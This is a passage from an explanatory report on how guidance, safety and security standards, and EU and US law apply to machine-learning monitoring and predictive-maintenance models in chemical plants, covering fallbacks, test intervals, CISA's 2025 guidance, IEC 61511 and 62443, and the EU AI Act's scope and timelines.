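A fallback lets the plant run without the model. In the butane example, engineers could make the controller ignore the soft sensor whenever its estimate differed from the laboratory result by more than 0.2 percentage points, and control the column by temperature instead. A bias of 0.3 points would trigger the switch at the next laboratory result, while the largest bias that would not, 0.2 points, would let the true butane content settle at 2.0%, which customers still accept. The fallback works only if engineers maintain the older control scheme and operators still practise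 using it.

Plants can also limit how far a model may postpone inspections and tests. For a safety valve, the formula PFD ≈ λT/2 gives the longest permissible test interval:

T_max = 2 × PFD_target / λ

HSE's example valve develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If the plant's risk calculation needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.04 or better, the longest allowable interval between tests is 2 × 0.04 / 0.016 = 5 years. A model could bring the test forward but not delay it past that date. A fixed deadline helps with ordinary machines too. In the invented pump example, a compulsory inspection on day 15 would have found the wear five days before the failure, whatever the false readings showed.

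### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 recommends several of these measures. It is voluntary and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI for the task, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
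4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a newer one. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, advises plants to adopt AI only if clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the model, so that the model has no lasting access to the plant network. They advise buyers to get vendors to commit by contract to disclosing which AI features a product contains, where its models come from and where they run, and to warning customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and they should be able to switch its AI features off.

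CISA and its partners recommend setting performance and safety thresholds in advance and returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses, because people who rely on a model can lose the skills they need when it fails.

The agencies' strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The warning applies to a maintenance assistant that decides when to test a shutdown valve, which is a safety decision, but not to one that summarises old work orders.

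The guidance is weaker on missed failures. It includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that should detect likely failures in an industrial generator 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. The assessment lists the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, but not that the generator could fail because the system gave no warning, although the list of requirements does include reliable failure detection. A plant that copied this assessment for a pump handling flammable liquid would leave out missed failures, which are the more dangerous error.

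A more useful example in the guidance shows how to supervise a predictive-maintenance model. The model can read plant data but not change them. The plant logs and timestamps every input and output, checks the predictions for statistical outliers, and regularly has specialists try to attack the system. Investigators would be able to see the model's exact input in the log. The outlier check could still miss a slow drift.

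### Zero trust in operational technology

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US government departments and agencies, covers the networks around such models. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is inside the network. Defenders assume an intruder has broken in and try to limit how far the intruder can go.

Several of the recommendations would restrict attacks on a monitoring model:

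- Separate control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the other.
- Set read and write permissions for individual data points in controllers. A model's account could then read a temperature without being able to change a setpoint.
- Keep the plant's login system apart from the office's, because stolen office passwords have helped intruders move into plant networks.
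- Limit and monitor access by vendors and other outside companies.

CISA recommends a formal management-of-change process, in which engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review each change beforehand and the plant takes a full backup before and after it. If a plant applied this process to its models, nobody could retrain a detector or raise an alarm threshold without a review, and engineers could restore the previous version if the new one turned out to be poisoned.

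Office security measures can be dangerous in a plant. A login system that locks out an operator during an emergency could do more harm than an intruder, so the guide insists that plants plan and document emergency access in advance. It also warns that scanning a network for weaknesses can knock old controllers offline.

### IEC 61511 and safety systems

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. A plant that follows it analyses its hazards, decides how much each protection layer must reduce the risk, and then designs, tests and maintains the safety system to achieve that reduction. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

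| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, the ordinary control system must be separate enough that its failure doesn't compromise the safety system. A plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protection layer in the ordinary control system. On the same reasoning, it shouldn't claim more than that for an alarm from a monitoring model. The standard's 2016 edition also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, which should identify any path from the model's server to the safety logic.

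The standard's testing requirements indirectly limit how a plant can use a maintenance model. Engineers calculate the interval between tests from the required probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the plant must have a procedure for reviewing any test it defers. A model's prediction that a valve is healthy does not count as a test. Doubling the test interval of a function with a PFD of 0.006 raises the PFD to about 0.012, which lowers the function from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to SIL 1.

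Before a learned model could perform the safety function itself, engineers would need to show that it fails rarely enough, and the available evidence falls far short of that. The best network of Agarwal and colleagues missed about 3.6% of simulated cases. Even if that were a valid probability of failure on demand for a real plant, the network would reach only safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which IEC 61511 builds, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

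IEC 61511 suits plants that keep machine-learning models outside the safety system. It gives little guidance on checking a model that only advises operators, even if they have come to rely on it.

### IEC 62443 and industrial security

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, service companies and equipment makers. Owners divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, which are called conduits. Safety equipment belongs in its own zones. The historian, the model's server and the vendor's cloud would probably need different zones as well, with a rule for what may pass along each conduit.

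Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with skills specific to industrial systems, and level 4 against attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. Most of the attacks in the experiments on anomaly detectors would need the kind of attacker covered by level 3 or 4, because they require knowledge of the process as well as access to its data.

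The requirements cover logins, permissions, the integrity of software and data, restricted data flow, and logging. They would make it harder for an intruder to alter the historian, swap a model file or change an alarm threshold, but they can't establish that a reading was correct when it left the sensor. The series also has no test of how much a model's accuracy falls when its inputs shift slightly, so a plant could meet the standard with a classifier that tiny input changes can fool.

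### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards bodies are working on part of this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect against errors by an AI controller, and using AI to design safety functions. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that because the document is a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

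Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. Part 1 will cover the same three situations and work alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which will give examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's page *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

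A soft sensor that feeds a controller is closest to the second situation, a conventional safety function around an AI controller. An anomaly detector that only informs an operator doesn't fit any of the three situations well. CISA and its partners also note that current international AI standards are mostly written with office computing in mind, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards plants require.

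### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the attacks that researchers have tried on monitoring models. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, tampered model components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Companies that use a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. However, these duties have not yet taken effect and will probably never apply to many monitoring models in chemical plants.

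An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the list of critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include chemical production.

The other route to high-risk status is through regulated products, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres. A model is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, provided that EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. A model that a company trains on its own historian data to watch a whole site usually isn't part of any one product, so this route normally wouldn't cover it.

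The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component counts only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that developers use only for convenience or to optimise performance don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

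The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as an example of a safety component of pressure equipment. Under the draft, detecting a worn part can also be a safety function if the part's failure could hurt someone, so a predictive-maintenance model supplied with such equipment might qualify. A soft sensor that only affects product quality would not, because the draft excludes purely financial loss.

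An AI system described as an optimiser can still be a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of a system that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Such a system is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a soft sensor that sets the fuel-to-air ratio of an industrial furnace could also be a safety component.

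The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, also a draft, are more lenient. The page treats predictive maintenance of gas pipelines as outside the high-risk rules because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It classes an anomaly detector in a power grid as high-risk if it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown, but not if a human operator checks its findings. The same control-room detector could fit both descriptions. The pipeline example also assumes that the safety systems are independent, although the Triton attackers reached a safety system and a misled maintenance model can weaken one by delaying its tests.

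The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules:

| High-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of listed infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product or its safety component | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the new start date to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Private companies' systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as such a change, which matters for a detector that a plant updates every month.

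The amendment moved machinery, which includes many pumps and compressors, out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a plant with an ordinary monitoring model has one main duty under the Act, to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty applies only if the model counts as AI under the Act, and a simple statistical chart may not.

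### Major accidents and network security in the EU

Older EU laws apply to a plant whatever software it uses. The Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set amounts. For chlorine, the basic duties start at 10 tonnes and the stricter ones at 25 tonnes. All operators of these sites must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and those above the higher limit must also submit a safety report to the authorities.

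The directive doesn't mention learned models, but it requires a site's safety management to cover alarms, changes to the plant, and the monitoring of ageing and corroding equipment. If a company replaced scheduled inspections of a corroding pipe with a model's predictions, inspectors could ask how the company knew the model worked. The directive sets no accuracy requirement or attack test for judging the answer.

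The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which each member state puts into national law, covers network security. It applies to medium-sized and large chemical manufacturers, broadly those with at least 50 staff, as well as oil refiners. These companies must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and control access to their systems. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

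A monitoring model and its historian fall under these duties because they are part of the company's network and information systems. However, an incident is significant only if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so a company might never have to report a few altered temperature readings that delayed a pump repair.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 manufacturers must also design products securely and supply security updates. These rules should make model software harder to tamper with, but they don't cover models that a plant builds for its own use.

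### Accident and security rules in the United States

The United States had a security programme for chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. CISA ran it for about 3,200 high-risk facilities, which had to protect their dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage. One of its standards covered cyberattacks, including unauthorised access to process controls. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, and CISA lost the power to inspect sites or enforce their security plans. Coast Guard cybersecurity rules that took effect in July 2025 cover some waterfront plants, but not chemical plants in general.

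Two US accident-prevention rules still apply. The Process Safety Management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding community. Both cover sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. For chlorine, the threshold is 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms) under OSHA's standard and 2,500 pounds (about 1,130 kilograms) under the EPA's programme, both far below the European limits. The EPA expanded its programme in 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the additions, but the core duties predate those additions.

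Three of OSHA's requirements bear directly on monitoring models:

- The company must analyse its hazards and update the analysis at least every five years, including what happens if a safeguard fails. If it counts a model's warning as a safeguard, it should consider what happens when the warning doesn't come.
- It must inspect and test equipment such as pumps, relief systems, alarms and emergency shutdowns as often as manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend, and more often if experience shows the need. A model's prediction alone doesn't justify a longer interval.
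- It must review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them. Replacing calendar-based maintenance with a model's advice would normally be such a change.

Neither programme specifies how well a model must resist attack, and no US federal law appears to do so for monitoring models in chemical plants.

The table shows how the European and American rules apply to four kinds of model at a site that holds enough dangerous material for the accident rules to cover it.

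| Model | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector that the plant built and that only advises operators | Usually not high-risk; Seveso rules on alarms and changes apply | Hazard analysis and review of changes |
| Model supplied with pressure equipment that triggers a shutdown | High-risk from August 2028 if an outside body must assess the equipment | Inspection and testing of the shutdown system; no AI-specific rule |
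| Model that schedules tests of a shutdown valve | High-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product; Seveso rules on equipment condition apply | Test intervals must follow good engineering practice |
| Soft sensor that affects only product quality | No safety rule for the model; NIS2 covers its network at larger companies | No specific safety or security rule |

A small plant below all these thresholds may face no specific rule on its monitoring models. It still has general duties. US employers, for example, must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. It is doubtful that a manipulated model counts as a recognised hazard while no plant has publicly reported an attack on one.
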